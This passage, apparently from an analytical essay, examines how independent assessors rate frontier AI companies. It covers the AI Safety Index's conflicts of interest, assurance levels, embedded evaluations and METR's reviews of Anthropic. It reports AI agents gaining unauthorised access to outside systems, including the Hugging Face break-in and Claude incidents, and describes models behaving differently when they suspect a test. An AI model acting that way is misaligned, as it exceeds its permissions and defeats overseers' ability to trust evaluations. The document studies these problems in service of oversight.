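Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a firm influences the firm's scores in specific categories.

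A rater effect would be hard to spot in the AI Safety Index. According to the institute, Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. It may be better in most of them, but reviewers who already think of Anthropic as the careful company could also be giving it the benefit of the doubt where the evidence is thin.

Two other ratings cover many of the same companies. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, their published plans for handling catastrophic risks. It did so before Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models and business. Both ratings are closer in time to the Winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index than to the Summer edition.

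| Company | AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | SaferAI | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 34% | In the top two of six* |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 33% | In the bottom two of six* |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 20% | In the middle two of six* |
| xAI | 1.17 | 16% | 14 out of 100 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 21% | In the bottom two of six* |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | Not rated | 32 out of 100 |
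| Alibaba | 0.98 | Not rated | 26 out of 100 |

*Among the six companies that the Transparency Index has scored in all three of its editions.

Anthropic does well in all three, while OpenAI and xAI do much better in the AI Safety Index than in the Transparency Index. Most of that difference probably comes from scope. The Transparency Index covers what data a company trained its models on, how large they are and how people use them. Stanford CRFM found that developers who release open-weight models, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do, tend to disclose more. xAI tied for last in the Transparency Index, but by the Winter edition of the AI Safety Index it had published a safety framework and answered the institute's survey, both of which count in that index.

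IBM scored highest in the Transparency Index, with 95. The AI Safety Index doesn't grade IBM, so a reader who relied on that index alone wouldn't learn how much more an AI company can disclose than the graded companies do.

Changes in measurement can also make ratings hard to compare from year to year. The average score in the Transparency Index fell by 17 points in a year, to 41, but the researchers had rewritten the indicators and made several stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves, including Anthropic, and may have missed things the companies would have pointed out.

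SaferAI's ratings can be compared more closely with the AI Safety Index, because one of the Index's domains also covers safety frameworks. In Summer 2026, the Index's reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. SaferAI ranked the companies in the same order, except that it put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. It credited Meta with more explicit commitments to work out how a disaster could unfold, and marked Google DeepMind down for leaving itself discretion with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The rankings differ because the two assessments measured the frameworks differently, although both companies had also revised their frameworks by the time the Index's reviewers read them.

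The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because SaferAI devised the indicators for that domain of the AI Safety Index and gave the Future of Life Institute the underlying evidence, though only the institute's reviewers did the grading. An earlier grading sheet, the institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), contains percentage scores for each company in what appears to be SaferAI's format. Reviewers who saw those scores would have found them hard to ignore.

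SaferAI's ratings also show that weighting can change the ranking when scores are close. SaferAI weights four parts of risk management equally, and Anthropic beats OpenAI by one point because it scores higher on governance, 49% against 35%. If governance counted for 15% instead of 25%, with the other three parts sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first.

SaferAI is more open than the institute about how it reached its scores. One or two researchers scored each framework against 65 criteria with fixed weights, and two more checked the results for consistency. SaferAI then published its reasons for every score, more than 100,000 words in all, so readers who disagree can find the judgment they dispute. It also disclosed a conflict of interest. It had helped the Emirati company G42 write its safety framework, which then came third of the 12, with 24%.

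Fixed criteria may leave out something that an experienced reviewer would notice. SaferAI's criteria mostly concern whether a framework describes a process, so a company could meet one by setting a danger threshold too high for any model to reach. A reviewer with discretion could mark the company down for that.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG raters should not agree on one method, because this would fix an imperfect measure in place and make it easier for companies to manipulate. They also found that conflicting ratings can still contain useful information. In a 2025 article also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg favours standardising what companies disclose while leaving raters free to interpret it. He expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single outcome to check them against. AI safety ratings also lack such an outcome.

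The differences in scope may matter most to a business choosing an AI supplier. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model will perform, and that a good grade for governance or disclosure doesn't show how well a model would resist an attack.

### Have the grades changed what companies do?

The Future of Life Institute hopes that comparing companies publicly will put "reputational pressure" on them to improve. The clearest sign that this might work is Anthropic's handling of its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025, the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* advised Anthropic to publish the full policy, as OpenAI had done. By December, Anthropic had given the institute more details and promised to release a public version. It had published one by the Summer 2026 edition.

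The timing is consistent with the Index having had an effect, but Anthropic could have had other reasons, such as the law protecting AI whistleblowers that California passed in September 2025. The institute gave similar advice in December 2025 to three other companies without a public policy, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and none of them had published one six months later.

Some companies have also changed whether they answer the Index's survey. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the Winter edition, Cumming (2025) called the five survey responses "a win for transparency". Meta, which was not among the five, completed the survey for the next edition after the reviewers urged it to, and its score rose by 0.22. xAI stopped answering, and its score fell by 0.52.

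Those two changes don't show that answering the survey explains the scores, let alone that it makes a company safer. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and the reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children. But a company that answers gives the reviewers more to credit, so some of any improvement in its score may come from better disclosure rather than better practice.

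The companies have mostly ignored the panel's more demanding recommendations or moved in the opposite direction. The December 2025 edition recommended that Anthropic and OpenAI replace vague danger thresholds with measurable ones, and the next edition repeated the advice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Publishing a policy requires little sacrifice, but a company that pauses could lose its lead over its rivals, and a slightly better grade is unlikely to make up for that.

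A fairer test would compare companies the panel grades with similar ones it doesn't. Mistral could have been a small test case, since it entered the Index only in Summer 2026 and had not published the safety framework it promised in 2024. But the EU is beginning to enforce its own safety rules for general-purpose models, so if Mistral publishes a framework now, it will be hard to tell whether the F influenced that decision.

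## Can a panel without company money still be biased?

A panel that takes no company money can still have reasons to favour one conclusion. The convener may want results that support its campaigns, the members may have made up their minds about the technology years ago, and a government may have the power to replace them or rewrite their report.

### The convener's campaigns

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies and also campaigns to restrict them. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the institute organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar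 campaign for AI safety rules in the United States. The institute's *Finances* page shows that it spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, more than the $5.0 million it spent on its own staff.

These campaigns overlap with what the AI Safety Index measures. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing the superintelligence statement, another covers how they try to shape AI safety laws, and a third covers whether their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A company that tests its models carefully but considers the danger exaggerated would lose marks for that opinion.

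Grading opinions makes some sense, because people who don't believe in a danger are unlikely to prepare for it. Grading the endorsement makes less sense, since a company could sign the statement and change nothing else.

The endorsement can change a company's overall grade only slightly. If reviewers weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, the endorsement would count for a sixtieth of the overall grade, so going from an F to an A on it would add about 0.07 points (4.0 / 60). That could still change a published letter grade, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

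Low grades help the institute make its case for regulation. When the Summer 2026 edition came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", a claim that would have been harder to make if the companies had received high grades. But the institute also needs the companies' cooperation, and a company that expected an F whatever it did would have little reason to answer the survey's 35 questions. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that the number of companies answering it "shows that they care".

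The Future of Life Institute has several safeguards against bias. It leaves all the scoring to the reviewers and publishes the grading sheets and survey answers, so a company can point out anything the staff missed. The staff follow the same search procedures for every company and brief reviewers on Chinese regulation, so that reviewers don't judge Chinese companies by Western habits of disclosure. Thirty-five of the 37 indicators came from the previous edition, which makes it harder to tailor the questions to a company the institute dislikes.

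These measures mainly protect one company from being treated worse than another. They do less to prevent bias in the institute's choice of questions, which it makes before any reviewer sees the evidence.

### Donors with stakes in the graded companies

The institute accepts no donations from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. But it accepts money from individuals, and two of its past donors have had large stakes in companies it grades.

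Elon Musk, who founded xAI, provided seed money for the institute's first grant programme soon after the institute was founded in 2014. The institute's largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a computer programmer who made an unconditional gift in 2021 and has no role in its decisions. Part of his gift serves as an endowment. The institute did little fundraising in 2025 and drew on its reserves to help pay for spending of $46 million, so it has less need to please next year's donors than an evaluator that has to fundraise for its budget every year.

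The more serious conflict involves Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who has given the institute money and is one of its five directors. Anthropic (2021) announced that he had led its first large investment round, which raised $124 million. *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire"), published by Forbes.kz in November 2026, described what became of that investment.

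Tallinn therefore helps govern the organisation that grades Anthropic, and Anthropic gets the highest grade. Unless he has sold his stake, this is a conflict of interest. The Future of Life Institute says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. On its funding page, it does not mention his investment in Anthropic or say whether he stays out of decisions about the Index.

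Tallinn's public statements don't sound like attempts to protect an investment. He told Semafor that he had invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care", and that this plan had failed (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). He was disappointed that Anthropic had not signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. According to Dina's *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026), he called for a halt to AI training in December 2026.

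A halt would probably lower Anthropic's value. However, Tallinn would let companies keep using their current models, which would suit a company that already had one of the best. Dina notes that some critics dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead.

The grades offer little sign that either man influenced them. Musk's company received a failing grade, and Anthropic also did well in ratings by SaferAI and Stanford, which the institute does not run. In November 2026 Tegmark signed the statement condemning Anthropic that is discussed in Constantin (2026), *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*. He would have been unlikely to sign it if he were trying to protect a fellow director's shares in the company. However, the next panel may now have to grade a company that the institute's chair has publicly condemned.

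### What the reviewers already believed

Axios pointed out that the panel includes researchers and advocates who "share significant concerns about advanced AI", and named Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. At a United Nations conference in Geneva on the day of its report, Russell described the behaviour of AI systems in tests as "big, flashing red warning lights".

Russell also signed the superintelligence statement. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes him as calling it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". The institute doesn't reveal which reviewers graded which domains, but if Russell graded Information Sharing, he was judging whether companies had endorsed a statement he had signed.

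Encode, the group that reviewer Sneha Revanur runs, has opposed OpenAI, one of the graded companies, in court. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Encode had asked to file a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Encode said Russell supported the brief. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including the Future of Life Institute.

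Several of the nonprofits called the subpoenas intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that their opposition raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk had nothing to do with his group.

The Index's governance domain covers a company's legal structure, the issue Encode had gone to court over. OpenAI got a C in that domain in Summer 2026, the second-best grade after Anthropic's B. The grade doesn't look like retaliation, but nobody can say what a panel without this history would have given.

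Unlike a financial tie, a shared belief that advanced AI is dangerous would tend to lower every company's grade. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, and three of them marked every company one step (0.3 points) lower because of that belief, the overall scores would fall by 0.3 × 3 / 7, or about 0.13 points. In that case, removing the effect would have raised OpenAI to a C+ and Anthropic to a B-, but the companies would have finished in the same order.

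Panellists' convictions can also affect the ranking if they influence what counts as safe. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models like its own, whose users decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. At least one indicator does put developers of these models at a disadvantage. It rates developers on whether they stop people from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training), which is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the model.

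However, that indicator explains little of Mistral's F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and both got a C- in Current Harms, the domain that contains the indicator. Mistral failed that domain and four others, including those on safety frameworks and governance. A company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not its models are open.

Mistral also argued, more persuasively, that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk. The institute acknowledges that its measures of current harm don't capture the concentration of power. A panel that worried more about concentrated power than about losing control of AI might choose different indicators and rank Mistral higher, even with no more company money involved than there is now.

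### Is a conviction a conflict of interest?

In 2005 a Scottish judge rejected a lifelong smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco. He considered the company's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the smoker's unpaid experts, who had devoted their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, use the case to show what can happen when people treat strong beliefs as a conflict of interest.

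Bero and Grundy argue that every scientist has beliefs, training and a reputation to think about. If all of these counted as conflicts, conflicts would seem unavoidable and people would stop trying to remove the ones they could. They offer three rules of thumb for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest:

1. It is possible, at least in theory, to eliminate a conflict. An investigator can sell shares but can't give up her training.
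2. A conflict pushes judgement in a consistent direction, as sponsorship does towards the sponsor.
3. A conflict's influence can spread well beyond one person, as when an industry funds a whole field.

Opponents of excluding panel members for their beliefs accept that personal relationships can create a conflict of interest even when no money is involved. But they argue that excluding people for their beliefs makes the remaining members look neutral, when those members have beliefs too. They cite an analysis of FDA advisory committees that had excluded members for "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every exclusion was followed by a decision that favoured industry, and no committee had excluded anyone for supporting a product. The exclusions may not have caused those decisions, but excluding only a product's critics is unfair.

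Other writers take non-financial interests more seriously. *Beyond Money* (2020), about doctors who refuse to provide treatments on moral grounds, argues that a moral belief can bring personal benefits, such as the respect of colleagues who share it. Moral interests may therefore create stronger conflicts than money does. An AI researcher who has warned of extinction for ten years might lose standing among friends and allies by giving a company an A. *Understanding “interests”* (2025) concedes that researchers have studied non-financial conflicts less than financial ones, but finds growing evidence that non-financial conflicts can cause problems too.

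NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, takes a similar view in its rules. Under *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a "personal non-pecuniary interest" can include publicly stating a clear opinion on the matter under review, if someone could reasonably see it as biasing the person's reading of the evidence. It can also include holding office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in the outcome. Under a rule like this, Revanur's position and Russell's signature would both need to be declared.

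People disagree partly because they have different interests in mind. Bero and Grundy point out that a scientist seeking fame could find it on either side of a debate, so nobody can predict how ambition will bias their judgment. The effect of a belief someone has already published is easier to predict. For example, a person who has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence will probably be harder to satisfy about a company's plans for building it.

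Their rules of thumb give different answers for different interests connected with the Index.

| Interest | Could someone eliminate it? | Likely direction | How far its influence reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's belief that advanced AI is very dangerous | Not at will | Lower grades for most companies | Mainly that reviewer's grades |
| A reviewer's post at a campaign group | Yes, by leaving the post | Lower grades for companies the group opposes | Mainly that reviewer's grades |
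| A director's shares in a graded company | Yes, by selling them | A higher grade for that company | The whole Index, if the director takes part in decisions about it |
| The institute's campaigns | Yes, by handing the grading to another body | Results that support the campaigns | The whole Index, through the indicators, evidence and choice of reviewers |

On these tests, the institute's campaigning looks more like a conflict of interest than any reviewer's beliefs do. The institute's beliefs help determine what all seven reviewers see, while a reviewer's beliefs affect only that reviewer's grades. Bero and Grundy might disagree, since they list an organisation's advocacy positions among ordinary interests. But they object to corporate sponsorship because it amplifies one viewpoint, which a panel's convener can also do.

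The opposite policy would be to recuse anyone with a strong public position. Removing Revanur and the three reviewers Axios named would leave three people. If reviewers disagreed as much as the previous section assumed, the standard error would rise from 0.26 to about 0.40. The institute could recruit replacements, but most experts on AI safety have commented publicly on how dangerous AI is. Those who think the danger is overblown also hold a strong view, which might favor the companies.

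Bero and Grundy propose that panels awarding research grants keep people with strong opinions and recruit others who disagree with those people. Prospective members would write a statement about their background and how it might influence their decisions. The organisers would use these statements to look for missing viewpoints, and later publish a summary of them with the results. The rules for financial conflicts are stricter. The chair should have none, fewer than half of the members should have any, and members who do should withdraw from the decisions their conflicts affect.

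The Future of Life Institute could adopt much of this without revealing anyone's grades. It already looks for geographic diversity and a mix of technical and policy expertise. The published biographies describe several people who campaign on AI risk, but none identifies a reviewer as a sceptic of catastrophic risk or an advocate of open models. Adding one of each would let readers see whether people who disagree about the danger of AI can still agree about which companies are careful, though it wouldn't make the panel neutral.

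### When governments control the panel

On 9 June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Kennedy, a longstanding critic of vaccines, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee. He cited a 2009 inspector general's report that found omissions in 97% of the disclosure forms from the agency's outside advisers. The forms dated from 2007, and an incomplete form doesn't prove a conflict of interest.

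Two months after the dismissals, Genevieve Kanter, who had earlier studied the FDA committee votes, published more recent figures with colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*. The share of vaccine committee members reporting a conflict of interest had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, and personal income from vaccine makers, such as consulting fees, had become rare. Members declared their own conflicts, so the figures could miss unreported ties, but they don't support the idea that the problem had been getting worse.

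Kennedy's department also justified the dismissals by saying that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. Two days after the dismissals, Kennedy named eight new members. Reuters reported that two of them had earned money as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. In December 2025, the new committee voted to end the longstanding recommendation that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine.

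The dismissed members were independent of vaccine companies, but that did not protect them from the official who appointed the committee. He could remove them by claiming they had conflicts of interest. A broad definition of a conflict makes this easier, because if it includes publicly stated opinions, an official can find a conflict in almost any qualified expert.

Governments approve, line by line, the Summary for Policymakers produced by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. They can't, however, quietly replace the panel's findings with their own. Oweke says that governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. He also says the politicisation of climate change has made approval increasingly difficult. Tucker and colleagues consider the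 approval process a greater threat to the IPCC's independence than its funding.

Approval requires consensus among the governments, so none of them can dictate the text, but a single government can hold up a sentence until the others agree to weaken or drop it. The economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the IPCC's 2014 report on limiting emissions, said government representatives deleted almost 75% of the summary of his chapter on international cooperation because each controversial passage made at least one of them uncomfortable. The full chapter, which far fewer people read, stayed as the scientists had written it.

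In return, governments that have approved a summary can't easily dismiss it as someone else's opinion. This was part of the argument over the UN's AI panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Because the panel can write its own rules, its members are freer than the IPCC's authors to say something unwelcome, but governments can also ignore them more easily.

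## What can an independent assessor still fail to find out?

An assessor with no ties to a company and no strong opinions about AI can still be wrong about how safe the company is. The assessor may never see the evidence that matters, or may see it and not be allowed to publish it. Even if the assessor has full access, the available tests may not measure the danger.

### What public documents leave out

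The AI Safety Index panel has to take companies' official reports on trust, which the Future of Life Institute calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". Because companies decide what to disclose, the reviewers often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but has published little about them. They can't grade some things at all, such as how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

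The Summer 2026 edition put OpenAI first in Risk Assessment, citing its broad testing and use of outside testers. The institute had stopped gathering evidence the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The reviewers' judgment may still have been sound, since they gave OpenAI only a C+ in that domain and it may well have tested its models more widely than its rivals did. But they couldn't inspect the controls around OpenAI's internal tests, and those controls failed.

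A company can also publish a report in good faith and be mistaken. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while it was gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

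A panel reading the July statement would have had no reason to doubt its count of three incidents. Anthropic found the fourth while preparing records for an outsider, which suggests that outside scrutiny can help even before the outsider sees anything.

### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors tell readers how much confidence an audit can support. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to do the same, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

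| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, tested from outside over a few weeks or months, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Achievable, with early pilots complete | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems in greater depth over months, with internal records and interviews across departments | That the parts examined are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
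| AAL-3, high | Every model, including its inner workings, and any process or decision, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, mainly that nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Not yet feasible, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

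The AI Safety Index would fall below the first level, because its reviewers have no inside access.

After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but it applies only to that system and soon goes out of date. The auditor could miss abilities that take skill to draw out of a model, and would probably miss anything the company was hiding. Some other industries would not call such a brief check an audit.

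At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For example, the auditor might rerun some of the company's tests to check whether it had picked out the flattering results. Such an audit can expose sloppiness and gaps between policy and practice, but it could still miss sophisticated fraud and problems in the parts of the company that the auditor didn't examine.

An auditor who examines only a sample of decisions can easily miss a problem. Suppose a company skipped a required safety check in 1% of its decisions, and an auditor examines 50 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the decisions where the check was skipped is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%. The auditor would have to examine 299 decisions to bring that chance below 5%. Even 299 may not be enough if the company has a say in which decisions the auditor sees.

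AAL-3 would catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for such cases. It borrows from arms control verification and could be used, for example, to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Several audit teams would work separately, inspect buildings at short notice, and take apart samples of computer hardware to look for tampering.

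The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Even if companies met these recommendations, auditors would still be assuming that nobody was deliberately deceiving them.

### Working inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through the same kind of access that customers have. Such tests reveal little about how a company supervises the AI agents its own staff use, which may be more capable than anything it sells. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that evaluators should work inside the company. Governments already inspect nuclear plants, banks and meat producers on site.

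An embedded evaluator can ask an engineer what an odd log entry means and follow the answer to another system. A remote evaluator might never learn that the second system existed. Working on site can also be more secure, because the company doesn't have to send sensitive material elsewhere.

Charnock and colleagues count METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier company's internal systems. The three-week pilot covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring, so nobody could use it to judge the whole company, and METR hadn't designed it for that purpose.

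The second took place at OpenAI in July and August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on site for six days to find out what the agents had done and why. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

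The investigators couldn't query the model, which was a serious limit. They could read records of what the agents had written and done, but they couldn't recreate the situation with one detail changed. If they suspected that a particular instruction had caused the behaviour, for example, they couldn't remove it and see whether the agents still behaved that way.

Later embedded work at OpenAI was longer but still narrow. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the company's system for monitoring misaligned behaviour, according to METR's *Updates* page, which describes an October 2026 report on the work. They found new vulnerabilities, as the pilot at Anthropic had.

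Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, because an AI company can change its models and safeguards within weeks. They also want the company to give evaluators any further information they request, or explain its specific reason for refusing. None of the early assessments came close to this. An evaluator who is present for six days can investigate what has already gone wrong, but is unlikely to notice a problem nobody has thought to look for.

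### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has publicly reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk more often than any other outsider has reviewed those of a frontier company. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft. METR warned at the time that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

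Some reviews have been unfavourable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risk of its models automating AI research, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR wrote a second review to account for planned changes, and expected Anthropic to update its public report.

The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues covered a different danger, that misaligned models might cause a catastrophe while doing important work. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

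METR's only source was Anthropic's internal version of its own report, so it could judge whether the argument held together but could not check it against the company's systems. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An academic panel with only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did.

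METR had much more to work with in its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. The assessment resembles AAL-2 in length and access, although METR was investigating one question and not the company's safety practices as a whole.

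Readers got much less information than METR did. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without revealing it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

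Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because rivals who learned from the report how to speed up their research would add to the danger METR was studying. But the redactions also protect trade secrets, and an outsider can't tell how much of the material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. Anthropic let METR publish its estimate and disclose the redactions, so it was not trying to hide the finding itself.

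The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, not just its accuracy in reporting a measurement, and other experts might have judged the same evidence differently.

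The published evidence doesn't settle the question. In its main analysis, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This analysis used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR settled on about 2 but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

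Inside access let METR check Anthropic's public claims. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

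The public wording may have been accurate, but it left readers thinking that Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but argued that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Nobody working only from the public report could have made that argument nearly as well.

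Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, had argued for a higher standard of openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks reports should include enough evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions, so that as far as possible they don't have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. This would also let readers judge the evaluators, and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra thought the Hugging Face report came fairly close to that standard. The November assessment fell well short of it, though METR did not choose this.

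### When a model recognises a test

AI models can sometimes tell from the details of a task that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They may then behave better than they would in ordinary use, so even an assessor who has complete access and publishes everything could report behaviour that appears only in tests.

Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model that can deceive and can recognise when it is being tested could look harmless in tests and act differently once in use. It wants evaluators to have access to models' inner workings, which may contain signs of this that the models' answers don't show. Apollo would benefit from such access because testing models is its business, but other organisations have run into the same problem.

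In March 2026, METR, an independent assessor, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was low. But one of its main concerns was that evaluation awareness, the model's suspicion that it was being tested, might have weakened Anthropic's tests of whether the model was aligned (pursuing the goals its developers intended). Misaligned behaviour could therefore have gone undetected. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted report and other non-public material, but METR could not learn from any document how the model would have behaved if it had never suspected a test.

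Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also acknowledges, as one of its limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A test can also be hard to interpret when a model mistakes a real system for a simulated one. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. If a model breaks into a system it believes is simulated, that doesn't show it would break into one it knew to be real.

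Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for finding out whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on those tests. Many of the companies' safety claims are also too vague to confirm or disprove.

A favourable assessment is therefore informative only to the extent that it could have been unfavourable. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that an assessor would rate a safe model as low-risk 95% of the time.

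| Share of dangerous models the assessor would catch | Reader's estimate before the assessment | Reader's estimate after a low-risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 3% |
| 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 16% |

A low-risk rating from the weakest of these methods should hardly change the reader's mind, however honest the assessor is. METR's doubt in October about its own methods concerned the first column. Nobody has good figures for that column, because getting them would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous in the relevant way.

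### Better evidence, more dependence

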